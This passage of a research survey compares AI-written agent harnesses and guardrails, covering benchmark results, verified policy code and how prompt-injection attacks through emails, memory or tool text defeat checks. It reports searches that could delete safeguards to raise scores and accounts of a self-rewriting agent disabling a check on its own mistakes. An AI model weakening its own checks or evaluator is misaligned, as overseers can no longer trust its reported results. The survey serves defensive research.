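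On a text classification task, Lee and colleagues compared proposers that received different information about earlier attempts, and the full logs helped most. The median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy when the proposer had only code and scores, 34.9% when written summaries were added, and 50.0% with the full logs. A company that wants AI to repair a faulty guardrail should probably keep detailed records of what the agent did, because a count of passes and failures may not reveal the cause of the fault.

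On separate test questions, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and fed the model less than a quarter as much text. It also scored 2.9 points higher on average across nine datasets that the search had not used. In another experiment, a discovered harness that looks up solved examples raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level maths problems by 4.7 points over no lookup, but by only 1.3 points over a standard lookup method. The abstract describes the five models in this test as "held-out", but the search had used one of them.

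The weakest evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. With Opus 4.6, the discovered harness passed 76.4% of them and the better of the two hand-built harnesses it started from passed 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. The search had also used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that repeated tuning on this benchmark is standard practice and that splitting so small a set would have weakened the search. They also checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. This catches hard-coded answers, but a harness can be overfitted to the 89 tasks in ways that are harder to spot. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which organises the search as a tree of versions, is stricter because its proposer is never given the test tasks.

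Meta-Harness uses a strong model to write software for other models, often weaker ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had each model improve its own harness, in three stages:

1. **Weakness mining.** The agent attempts a set of tasks. The system groups the failures by what the evaluator rejected and which behaviour led to it. Two runs that both ended in a timeout may belong in different groups.
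2. **Harness proposal.** The same model receives these groups and suggests several small changes, each aimed at one kind of failure.
3. **Proposal validation.** The system tests each change on the original tasks and on a held-out set that the proposer never sees. It keeps a change only if the number of passes falls on neither set and rises on at least one.

They tried this with three models on three benchmarks. The pass rate rose in all nine combinations, here in percent over all tasks:

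| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | AppWorld (tasks across several apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

The largest relative gain was 132%, for Qwen on AppWorld. Most of the changes that survived promoted good working habits, such as creating the required output file early and not repeating a command that just failed. One was an instruction to stop and review progress after 50 tool messages.

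Two features of the experiment make these results look better than they are. Each harness was deliberately bare at the start, with a short prompt and basic file and shell tools, which left a lot of room for improvement. The "held-out" tasks were also used to decide which changes to keep, so they are not an untouched test. If a change had no effect, and chance alone moved the two pass counts up or down, independently and with equal probability, then about a quarter of the time neither count would fall. Roughly one useless change in four would therefore be kept. Repeating the runs, as the researchers did, makes harmful changes easier to spot but doesn't make useless ones less likely to be kept. Luck can't explain a rise from 44.4% to 85.0%, but it could easily explain GLM-5's gain on the held-out software repairs, which was one extra pass in 66 attempts.

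HarnessDev, a benchmark from September 2026, set a harder test by comparing generated harnesses with ones that engineers had refined for months. It gave six models a minimal starting point and a few example cases, and had them build and then revise a complete harness. It scored the harnesses on hidden tasks and on running cost. The generated harnesses matched or exceeded the mature human-built ones on writing, but lagged on code and on search and research.

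It is also unclear how much a better harness improves performance. Lee and colleagues cite a sixfold difference in performance between harnesses around the same model. But in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three widely used harnesses, then reran each combination. Swapping the harness changed about as many task outcomes as the rerun did. Where they could put a limit on the difference between two harnesses, the limit was 2 to 5 points, though one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another. Both findings can hold if most of the benefit comes from replacing a bad harness with a decent one. If so, AI can already do much of the routine work of writing a harness, and a lead of a point or two over a good human design means very little.

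### A model that writes its own limits

In a chess competition between language models, 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses came from illegal moves. Programmers usually address this problem by writing a checker for each game, but Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini-2.5-Flash write it instead.

The model writes two functions in Python:

- `propose_action` receives the board as text and returns a move.
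- `is_legal_action` receives the board and a move, and returns true or false.

In the main version of the experiment, the language model itself chooses the moves during play. The harness passes each move to `is_legal_action`. If the function returns false, the harness prompts the model again with a warning that the last move was illegal. So `is_legal_action` is a runtime monitor, and it is a symbolic guardrail even though a neural network wrote it.

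Training starts with a first draft of both functions. The harness plays ten copies of the game in parallel for up to 1,000 steps each, with the code choosing the moves, and ends a run when the code makes an illegal move or crashes. It samples up to five failures and combines their error messages. Gemini-2.5-Flash then receives the messages with the old code and writes a new version. What it revises depends on two verdicts, one from the generated check and one from the game engine, the program that runs the game:

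| Generated check | Game engine | Functions to revise |
|---|---|---|
| legal | illegal | both |
| illegal | illegal | `propose_action` only |
| legal | legal | neither |
| illegal | legal | no rule given |

A rewrite can break something that worked, so the newest version isn't always the best one to build on. The search keeps all versions in a tree, where each branch is a revision of its parent, and picks the next one to revise by *Thompson sampling*. For every version, it keeps a probability distribution over how promising that version is, based on its share of legal moves. It draws one random number from each distribution and revises the version with the highest number. This is usually a version with a high share of legal moves, but a weaker one is sometimes chosen, which helps when revising the leading version no longer improves it. Training stops when every move is legal or time runs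 out.

The researchers used 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. In some, they deleted the list of available moves from the board description so the code couldn't copy it. They ran each finished harness on new games, with ten random seeds and runs of 1,000 steps. In all 145, 100% of moves were legal.

The 145 games are less varied than they sound, because they include nine versions of the puzzle 2048 and thirteen of a dice game called Pig. The model got all thirteen Pig games right on its first attempt. The paper's average of 14.5 rounds of revision agrees with the average for the 32 games that the researchers later used for full matches. Nineteen of those 32 games took fewer than ten rounds, while chess took 64 and Othello 62.

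The check also improved play. In 16 two-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash with its check won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% against Flash without a check. In 16 one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without a check. Both models date from 2025. Pro played without a check and also made illegal moves, including almost one in five of its moves in Minesweeper. These comparisons don't show how much Pro would gain from a check.

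Lou and colleagues also tried removing the language model from play altogether. Here `propose_action` had to find good moves as well as legal ones, and the score for a version was

H = 0 if it makes an illegal move, and H = 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise,

where r is the game's reward, between 0 and 1. The resulting programs earned an average reward of 0.870 in the one-player games, slightly more than the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 still won more of the individual games, five to three, with eight ties. The programs made no illegal moves and cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640. They would have a further advantage in an office. A program of this kind doesn't interpret language, so instructions hidden in an email can't persuade it of anything. But few office tasks are as narrow as a one-player game.

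### What the perfect score leaves out

A legal-move rate of 100% means that every move the harness made was legal. It doesn't show that the harness would have allowed every legal move. Let L be the set of legal moves in some position and A the set of moves that the check allows. A perfect score requires only that A contain nothing outside L. Over-blocking is the share of legal moves that the check rejects:

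over-blocking = |L \ A| / |L|

White has 20 legal opening moves in chess. A check that allowed only one of them, such as moving the king's pawn two squares, would score 100% while wrongly blocking the other 19, or 95% of the legal moves. A more plausible faulty check would leave out an unusual rule, such as castling. It would also score 100%, because the harness would never attempt to castle.

Lou and colleagues did not measure how often the checks reject legal moves. The training procedure can't reliably correct this error, since it has no rule for revising a check that makes it. The only evidence is indirect and comes from the match results. An agent whose check rejected most good moves would presumably lose games, but adding the check lowered Flash's reward in only one of the 16 one-player games. In that game, Bandit, the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208, though 20 matches are too few to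 rule out chance. Severe over-blocking therefore seems unlikely in most of these games, but a smaller error, such as rejecting castling in chess, could easily go unnoticed.

The check also fell short of its perfect score in the matches. Some illegal moves got through in seven of the 16 one-player games that Flash played with it, although the harness "prevents all illegal moves" according to the abstract. The fifteen puzzle had the lowest share of legal moves, at 96.59%, but this was still a large improvement on the 84.70% that Flash managed without the check. In Peg Jump, the check cut the share of illegal moves from 32% to under 2%.

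The paper doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the moves came from a different source in the matches than in training. In training, the code chose the moves, so `is_legal_action` was mostly tested on the output of a function that the same model had written alongside it. If `propose_action` produced only legal moves, even a check that approved everything would have passed. In the matches, the language model chose the moves and may have made mistakes that the check had never been tested on. Another possibility is that the harness played an illegal move after several rejections. If the first explanation is right, this is a case of the common-mode failure described earlier, because the tests came from the same source as the code and did not cover the inputs it would receive in use.

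Even a corrected version of the experiment would be hard to repeat in an office, because the game engine is a nearly ideal source of feedback. It contains all the rules and checks every move automatically, up to 10,000 times in one round of training. A person would need 83 hours to judge 10,000 emails at 30 seconds each, and chess took 64 rounds. No engine can alert the office agent that half the subscribers to the "partners" list work elsewhere. Mistakes are also harmless in a game, whereas an agent learning the mail rule by trial and error would have to send some forbidden mail or practice in a realistic simulation.

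The researchers also left out nine TextArena games in which players act through free-form text, such as the deception game Mafia. This was sensible for a study of legal moves, but those games are the most similar to office work, where whether a message is acceptable can depend on its meaning. The remaining games, such as chess, also had opponents who were trying to win, but nobody who was trying to get an illegal move past the check, as an attacker does by sending the office agent hidden instructions to break the rule.

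The experiment is good evidence that a fairly weak model can write a useful check within a few dozen attempts when a machine can judge exactly whether a rule was followed. In games, adding legal moves to the tests should also be easy, since the engine can judge any move that the check rejects. Company rules rarely come with such an engine, so experiments on them have to start from written policies. Even where exact judging is possible, a check that passes every test may still fail on other cases.

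### What optimisation does to safeguards

In AutoHarness, the score measured rule-following. Most searches over harnesses score something else, and may then remove a safeguard because it lowers the score.

Suppose a company lets such a search improve the office agent, using a benchmark of 200 ordinary tasks. The address check wrongly blocks six of them, because the company has just bought a firm whose staff still use their old domain. Deleting the check raises the pass rate by 3 percentage points. It causes no failures on the benchmark, because none of the tasks involves an attack or a wrong address. The deletion would therefore satisfy the acceptance rule in Self-Harness, since passes rise and don't fall anywhere. Correcting the check's list of domains would be far better for the company, but it would raise the score by the same amount, so the score gives no basis for choosing it over the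 deletion.

A search may remove even a check that never blocks anything by mistake, because the check takes time and adds code, and some searches also reward lower cost. Zhang and colleagues recognise the general problem and write that higher-stakes changes would need stronger tests than an unchanged pass rate.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and use benchmark scores instead. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Secondary accounts also describe an agent that raised its score by disabling a check meant to catch its mistakes. If accurate, they give a clear example of the risk in replacing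 proof with a test that the agent can access.

The simplest protection is to keep safeguards and scoring code out of the files that the search may change. Self-Harness did this with its evaluator, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that selected which agents to develop further. Schneider's analysis requires this isolation for any monitor. Some newer systems make the isolation harder to maintain. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that changes its own tools while it works. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model to solve tasks and edit its harness within one set of actions, and studies repairs to the code that evaluates it. Such repairs can be useful because benchmarks contain errors, but a system that is allowed to repair its evaluator may also be able to weaken it.

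Isolation protects the safeguards a company already has. To get better ones from a search, the score has to reward them. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRAS*, try this with teams of cooperating agents. They provide a vocabulary of building blocks, some of which are safeguards, and train a small model to arrange them. The reward for a design is

R = αu + ρr<sub>ext</sub> + ηr<sub>int</sub> − βc

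where u is 1 if the team solves the task and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost. The term r<sub>ext</sub> starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation of a safeguard against outside attack, and r<sub>int</sub> does the same for internal failures.

The researchers attacked the teams with malicious prompts, corrupted memory, misleading tool instructions and harmful messages passed between agents. The teams' average performance over four benchmarks fell 2.13 points, from 74.27% to 72.14%, while the eleven other methods lost between 5 and 19 points. Some of that gap is expected, since most of the other methods had not been optimised to withstand attacks. Comparing AutoRAS with and without r<sub>ext</sub> in its reward is more informative. Without it, the drop under attack on maths problems grew from 2.47 to 8.85 points, so the safety term seems responsible for much of the benefit. The designs also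 held up fairly well against stronger attacks not used in training.

However, these numbers measure how often the team still solved the task under attack. They don't show how often an attack made the agents do something harmful, which matters for the office agent because it could send the minutes correctly and also forward the salary file. A language model reads the logs and identifies the violations that enter the reward. It agreed with human labels on 94.89% of 900 judgments, which leaves about 46 errors. That may be good enough for training, but a long enough search could come to favour designs whose violations the model tends to miss.

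Yue and colleagues set the safety weights ρ and η to 0.1, so the two safety terms together can add at most 0.2. If α is larger than that, a design that solves the task but violates every safeguard can score higher than an equally expensive design that fails the task but violates none. Raising the safety weights reduces this risk, but in their experiments it consistently lowered accuracy, which they attribute to overly defensive designs.

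The score that Lou and colleagues used for their game-playing programs does not let skill make up for breaking a rule. One illegal move makes the score 0, while a program that plays legally and loses still gets 0.5. This kind of score is better for a rule like "never send mail outside the company", provided that something can reliably detect violations. With a fallible judge, a single false alarm would reduce a good design's score to 0, and the search would favor designs that avoid anything that looks suspicious.

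Both kinds of score still measure a harness by what happens when an agent uses it. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reviews nine other benchmark studies of harnesses and finds that all of them infer quality from task results and none checks a harness clause by clause against a specification. This is a serious gap for a guardrail, because a benchmark may never trigger the rule that matters most.

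## Experiments in which AI turns written policies into checked code

Outside games, rules are usually written only in ordinary language. Since 2025, several groups have had language models translate these rules into code, and used a verifier or a logic solver to check the code before it guards an agent. These guardrails stop almost every attack in the benchmarks. It is less clear how much the proofs contribute, because a model often writes the specification as well as the code.

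### From a sentence to a proved function

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system from Google that turns a security request into a Python function. One of its prompts uses the office agent's rule as the example: the agent must not email addresses outside the company. The system handles such a request in five steps:

1. A model receives the request and a description of the agent, and writes a function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. It also lists the information that the function needs, such as the recipients.
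2. A model translates the same request into constraints, which are logical statements about when the function must allow or deny an action.
3. A model searches the request and the constraints for ambiguities and hidden assumptions, and puts questions to the user. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
4. A model writes tests and revises the function until the tests pass or the attempts run out.
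5. A model rewrites the constraints in the notation of Nagini, a verifier for Python code, and Nagini tries to prove that the function meets them. If it fails, a model uses the error message to revise the function or the constraints.

What Nagini proves is a *Hoare triple*, a form of statement that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969:

{C<sub>pre</sub>} p {C<sub>post</sub>}

If the precondition C<sub>pre</sub> holds when the program p starts, p will finish, and the postcondition C<sub>post</sub> will hold when it does. For the mail rule, C<sub>pre</sub> could require the input to be a list of text strings, and C<sub>post</sub> could require every address in the list to belong to the company's domain if the verdict is "allow". The verifier works out from the code what must be true at each point and checks that the postcondition follows.

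The proof assumes the precondition, so it doesn't cover inputs that violate it. If a model wrote the precondition "every recipient is an employee", even a function that allows everything would have a valid proof.

At runtime, the harness intercepts each proposed action. A model reads the agent's input, its output and any other available context, and extracts the values the function needs. The function then returns its verdict. Miculicich and colleagues use a model for the extraction because an agent's data may be unstructured, and fixed code would handle it less flexibly.

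They also compared several responses to a "deny". Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan gave an average task success rate of 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could still take the unsafe action. Blocking the suspicious tool call and asking for a new plan gave the best results.

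### How much the proof added

The main experiment used Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in four ways: hostile instructions in the user's prompt, hostile instructions in tool results, false entries in the agent's memory, and hidden triggers that alter its plan. The researchers also built a rival guardrail, a plain model judge that received the same information as VeriGuard and decided directly whether an action broke the rules. The table gives averages over the four kinds of attack, in percent:

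| Model in the agent | Attack success, no defence | Task success, model judge | Task success, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 49.1 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 68.4 | 85.1 |

(For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, the paper prints lower averages for the judge, 40.2% and 44.6%, which don't match its four separate results.)

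VeriGuard and the judge both reduced attack success to 0 for every model and every kind of attack, but VeriGuard's task success was 8 to 17 points higher. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong models can already detect simple violations, and that the hard part is stopping a violation without ruining the task.

Even that advantage may have little to do with verified code. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard's task success was 38.1% when the harness blocked the whole action and 44.6% when it blocked only the tool call, both slightly below the judge's 46.2%. VeriGuard beat the judge only when the harness also asked the agent for a new plan. The paper doesn't make clear how the harness responded to the judge's verdicts. If it didn't ask for a new plan, replanning could explain much of the gap. With the same model, the guarded agent completed slightly more tasks under attack (63.3%) than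 an unguarded agent did without attacks (61.7%), which suggests that replanning helped for reasons unrelated to security.

The researchers then added VeriGuard's stages one at a time. The generated function alone cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. Adding clarification and testing reduced it to 0%, before Nagini was used to verify the code. The proof may still prevent failures on inputs that were in neither the tests nor the benchmark, but this experiment couldn't measure any further reduction because no attacks were still succeeding when verification was added.

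Systems without proofs also do well. GuardAgent, an earlier system by Xiang and colleagues, has a model turn safety rules into code using functions that people wrote in advance. On a test of who may read which hospital records, GuardAgent was right in 98.7% of cases and VeriGuard in 100%. On a test of which users may do what on websites, GuardAgent scored 90.0% and VeriGuard 95.1%, though GuardAgent ran on an older model. AGrail, which keeps a memory of safety checks and has a model apply them, scored 98.4% on the website test with the same model as VeriGuard.

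In the website test, VeriGuard with GPT-4o stopped 99% of the forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it stopped were permitted. GuardAgent never stopped a permitted action but missed a fifth of the forbidden ones.

Kholkar and Ahuja's Policy-as-Prompt gives its rules to a judge model instead of generating code, so there is nothing for a verifier to prove.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

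Suppose a model makes the mistake described earlier, checking only how an address ends, for a company whose domain is example.com:

```python
def policy(recipients):
    for address in recipients:
        if not address.endswith("example.com"):
            return False
    return True
```

It also writes the specification that if the function returns True, every address in the list ends with "example.com". The proof is short. The loop moves past an address only if that address ends with "example.com", because otherwise the function returns False. The function returns True only after the loop has examined every address, so all of them have that ending. Any verifier that can reason about text strings should accept this proof.

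The company wanted something else, namely that the part of each address after the "@" be exactly "example.com":

| Recipient | Generated code | Generated specification | Company's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| bob@example.com | allow | allow | allow |
| sara@supplier.org | block | block | block |
| ann@badexample.com | allow | allow | block |

A proof against the right specification would have failed. Here the specification contains the same fault as the code, so the proof succeeds.

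The other stages of VeriGuard might not help. The generated tests may contain the same mistake. In the clarification stage, the user could correctly answer a question about whether subsidiaries count as part of the company without thinking of lookalike domains. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of the proof depends on a person checking that the generated constraints express what the user meant. That person would have to notice the missing "@" in "ends with example.com".

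A correct specification would still leave a gap, because the proof covers the function but not the model that extracts its input. Let R be the addresses to which the mail tool will really send the message, and E the list that the extracting model passes to the function. The proof establishes

allow ⇒ every address in E belongs to the company,

but the company needs the same statement about R. It follows only if R ⊆ E, that is, if the model leaves out no recipient. Suppose the agent is about to write to Bob and to an outsider, and a hidden instruction in an earlier email leads the extracting model to list only Bob. The function correctly allows a message to Bob, and the mail tool sends it to both.

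VeriGuard's own prompt contains an example of the problem. The extraction tool reads a request to email alex@example.com and Dona, whose address the request does not give, yet the expected output includes dona@example.com. If Dona worked for a supplier, the function would approve an address that the model had made up. A later prompt repeats the example with a lookup that supplies the address.

For the mail rule, a company can close this gap by having ordinary code read the recipients directly from the send request, as a Claude Code hook reads a file path. That doesn't work for rules that depend on meaning, such as whether a message contains personal data.

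### A guardrail that blocks every write

General-purpose code such as Python is hard to analyse, so another option is to have the model write rules in a restricted language. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, and an engine outside the agent evaluates the rules before each tool call.

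The pipeline starts with the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the written policy. Ordinary code turns the tool definitions into a schema that lists the tools and the fields each one takes. A model, Gemini 3 Pro, then proposes a set of rules, and two critics check them. The "hard" critic is deterministic and uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, references to things that aren't in the schema, rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic is a language model that judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. Both critics send their objections back to Gemini, which tries again.

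The abstract calls the resulting policies "formally verified", but the hard critic checks only that the rules are well formed and consistent. A Cedar version of the faulty mail rule would pass this check because it is valid, refers to a real field and blocks some messages. Only the soft critic, a trained model, could flag the fault.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on an agent that works with medical records, using an 88-rule policy for which Hong and colleagues had written 23 guardrails by hand. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe further restrictions from the code of the earlier tool server. Then they replayed recordings of earlier agent runs and counted how many the rules would have blocked.

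On the original, non-adversarial tasks with raw tools, 89 of 300 runs tried to write to the medical records, and the Cedar rules blocked them all. With more specialised tools, the rules blocked 79 of 84. Among runs that Hong and colleagues' guardrails had already filtered, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of 86.

The paper presents this as coverage, since the generated rules encode more of the policy than the hand-written ones. But the runs came from ordinary tasks, and an agent that can't write to the records can't place an order or enter a measurement. A single rule forbidding all writes would also have blocked 89 out of 89. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured enforcement coverage rather than utility, so we can't tell from their results whether the rules are precise or useless.

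One of the published rules forbids every write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. This rule and a near-duplicate each produced 416 blocks, more than any other rule. The written policy requires confirmation, so blocking an unconfirmed write isn't over-blocking if the rule matches the policy. But if the recorded runs included no user who could confirm, the rule would have blocked every write. A replay also can't show whether a blocked agent would have asked for confirmation and continued. Testing that would require live runs in which users confirm some of the writes.

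At least one pair of the published rules seems to over-block. The policy allows an agent to mark an order "stat", meaning immediate, only if the user asked for urgency, and a generated rule enforces this. A second rule, transcribed from the tool server, forbids any stated priority other than "stat". An agent ordering a routine test therefore can't mark it "routine" or "stat", and the order passes only if it gives no priority. A search for rules that can never hold together would miss this, because an order without a priority satisfies both. Hong and colleagues' server had the same restriction, which may have been harmless on the benchmark's tasks but would make no sense in a hospital.

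Other weaknesses lie outside Cedar. Separate code supplies the facts about the conversation that the rules rely on, such as whether the user has confirmed an allergy check. According to the comments in the rules, that code searches the user's messages for patterns such as "allergy", "checked" or "none", so a user who merely asks about an allergy might count as having confirmed the check. The base policy also allows any action that no rule forbids, so a dangerous action that nobody anticipated would go ahead.

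Mondl and colleagues write that in their field tests, overly narrow policies, which block too much, lead developers to disable the protection entirely. They rely on the soft critic to prevent this, but their experiment doesn't measure whether it did.

### Updates that a solver must approve

Fixing part of a specification in advance can keep it from copying the code's mistakes. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes and revises the rules, but a solver must show that each set of rules cannot violate certain predefined invariants before it goes into use.

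To make this possible, ActGov describes every proposed action with a fixed set of records, each of which has a short list of possible values. For the office agent, they might include whether the action sends something out, whether the user's task involves sending mail, and where the recipient's address came from: the user, a trusted lookup, hostile text or an unknown source. The rules refer only to these records. The solver, a program called Z3, then searches for a case in which the rules break an invariant:

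∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r is a combination of record values, Domain(r) means that r is legal, and v is a verdict. P(r, v) means that the rules give r the verdict v, and A(r, v) is the invariant.

Suppose the invariant is that the agent must never send mail to an address that came from hostile text, and the model proposes a single rule that allows sending whenever the task involves sending mail. Z3 finds a counterexample in which the task involves sending mail, the address came from hostile text and the verdict is "allow". The model might then add a rule that denies such cases. Z3 searches again and shows that no counterexample remains. This result covers every combination because there are finitely many. Administrators review the final rules before deployment.

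In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, with human review. It received tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks, and records of attacks that had succeeded. The researchers tested the rules on two benchmarks of prompt injection, AgentDojo and the more open-ended AgentDyn. They also tried the rules developed for one benchmark on the other. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model, the results in percent were:

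| Benchmark and rules | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, no defence | 76.7 | 72.9 | 8.6 |
| AgentDyn, its own rules | 60.0 | 51.1 | 0.7 |
| AgentDyn, rules from AgentDojo | 10.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, no defence | 87.8 | 83.9 | 6.1 |
| AgentDojo, its own rules | 75.5 | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, rules from AgentDyn | 22.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

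On AgentDyn, the guardrail reduced successful attacks from about 24 in 280 to 2, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 46 in 60 to 36. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage one attack can do. Two of the older defences in the comparison, CaMeL and ACE, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, so their perfect security there is not evidence of a useful defence. The researchers had adapted CaMeL to the test themselves, which may have hurt its results.

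The drop to 10% on unfamiliar tasks is more worrying, because an office agent receives new kinds of request all the time. Even the 60% may be optimistic. The researchers divided pairs of tasks and attacks into training and test halves, rather than dividing the tasks themselves, so the same ordinary task could appear in both. GPT-5.5 had therefore probably already received many of the tasks on which the researchers later measured usefulness.

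The solver can't prevent this kind of failure because invariants of the form "never allow X" only limit what the rules permit, so rules that deny everything satisfy all of them. Zhang and colleagues also ran the process for five rounds without human review, using different models to propose the rules. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7% every time. But the agent completed 53% of ordinary tasks with the rules from DeepSeek-v4-pro, and only about 30% with the rules from either of two other models. The quality of the proposing model affected the agent's usefulness much more than its safety.

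ActGov's proof also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour at runtime. ActGov criticises VeriGuard for verifying its logic separately from the states that agents meet at runtime, and uses the same records for verification and for runtime checks. However, a language model still fills in some of these records, including the source of each argument. If it labels an address from a hostile email as supplied by the user, the verified rules will allow the message. Choosing a label from a short list is easier than judging a whole action, and errors are easier to measure. But the solver's result, which covers every combination of labels, doesn't show whether the labels are correct.

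### How often models can prove their code

Researchers have also measured how well models write verified code in general. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and had models write code that provably meets them. Success rates varied widely by language, from 82% in Dafny to 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny passes most proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas Lean usually needs more explicit proofs. The problem sets also differed between languages.

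On an older test of pure Dafny verification, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, so finding the proof may no longer be the main obstacle for a short policy check with a correct specification. Bursuc and colleagues report that adding a plain-language description of the problem made no significant difference. This makes sense because the proof task concerns only the formal specification, so a model doesn't need to know what the program is for.

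Scores are far lower when the model has to write the specification as well. VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Rust, gives the model a plain-language description and requires a specification, a program and a proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 on one large part of it. The paper's own system, which divides the work among seven agents based on Opus 4.7, reached 7.79%. Newer models may do better. The vericoding benchmark's 44% for Rust came from different problems and computing budgets, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to writing specifications, but it is large enough to suggest that writing them is a major part of the difficulty.

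### Empty and mistaken specifications

A proof can succeed because the specification requires almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, a function that always returns 0 meets it, and the "verified" answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 0. The equivalent for the office agent would be a specification requiring only that the check return "allow" or "deny".

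They then measured how common such proofs are. Using Opus 4.7, they reproduced an earlier system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked properties of these programs such as termination, but not whether they compute the right answer.

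This result is better evidence about what "verified" means than about the model, which was following an example without a postcondition in the earlier system's prompt. Most of the programs were also correct, with 92.6% of all attempts passing the benchmark's basic tests. But someone told only that 99.1% of the programs had passed verification would have badly misunderstood what the verifier had established.

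The seven-agent system rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separate specification. Among its fully verified Rust programs, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves rather than from the specification. On VeriContest, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them also passed the benchmark's checks on whether the specification matched the problem. So a correct program with a valid proof can still have a poor specification, which matters if somebody later changes the program and relies on the proof to catch mistakes.

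*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) reports a similar weakness in assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs. Many model-written assertions either failed on correct programs or were too weak to reject faulty ones. The weakest possible assertion is "True", which never fails. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that few generated specifications contradicted themselves. The models mostly struggled to write specifications that compiled and were detailed enough for a proof. These failures are less dangerous in a guardrail because the verifier reports them.

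The specification in the mail example copies the code's mistake, though it is neither empty nor inconsistent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested for this problem. They collected 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave three models a faulty program and its written requirement, without mentioning the fault, and had them write a specification. If the specification is faithful to the requirement, the program should fail verification.

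Each of the three models wrote a specification that the researchers could confirm as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. The verifier couldn't parse many of the other specifications, and the rest were wrong in other ways. The dangerous cases, in which a faulty program passed verification, were fairly rare. In most of them, the specification had copied the program's error rather than being too weak. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 27 specifications copied the error and 6 were too weak.

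Most guardrail checks are simpler than contest programs, and GPT-5.5 copied the error more often in simpler programs. It did so in 16 of the 193 faulty programs without loops (about 8%), compared with 11 of the 710 with loops (under 2%). One likely reason is that proofs about loops often fail regardless of the specification, whereas a simple program can easily be proved to meet a mistaken one. The true numbers could be higher, since the researchers' automatic method couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

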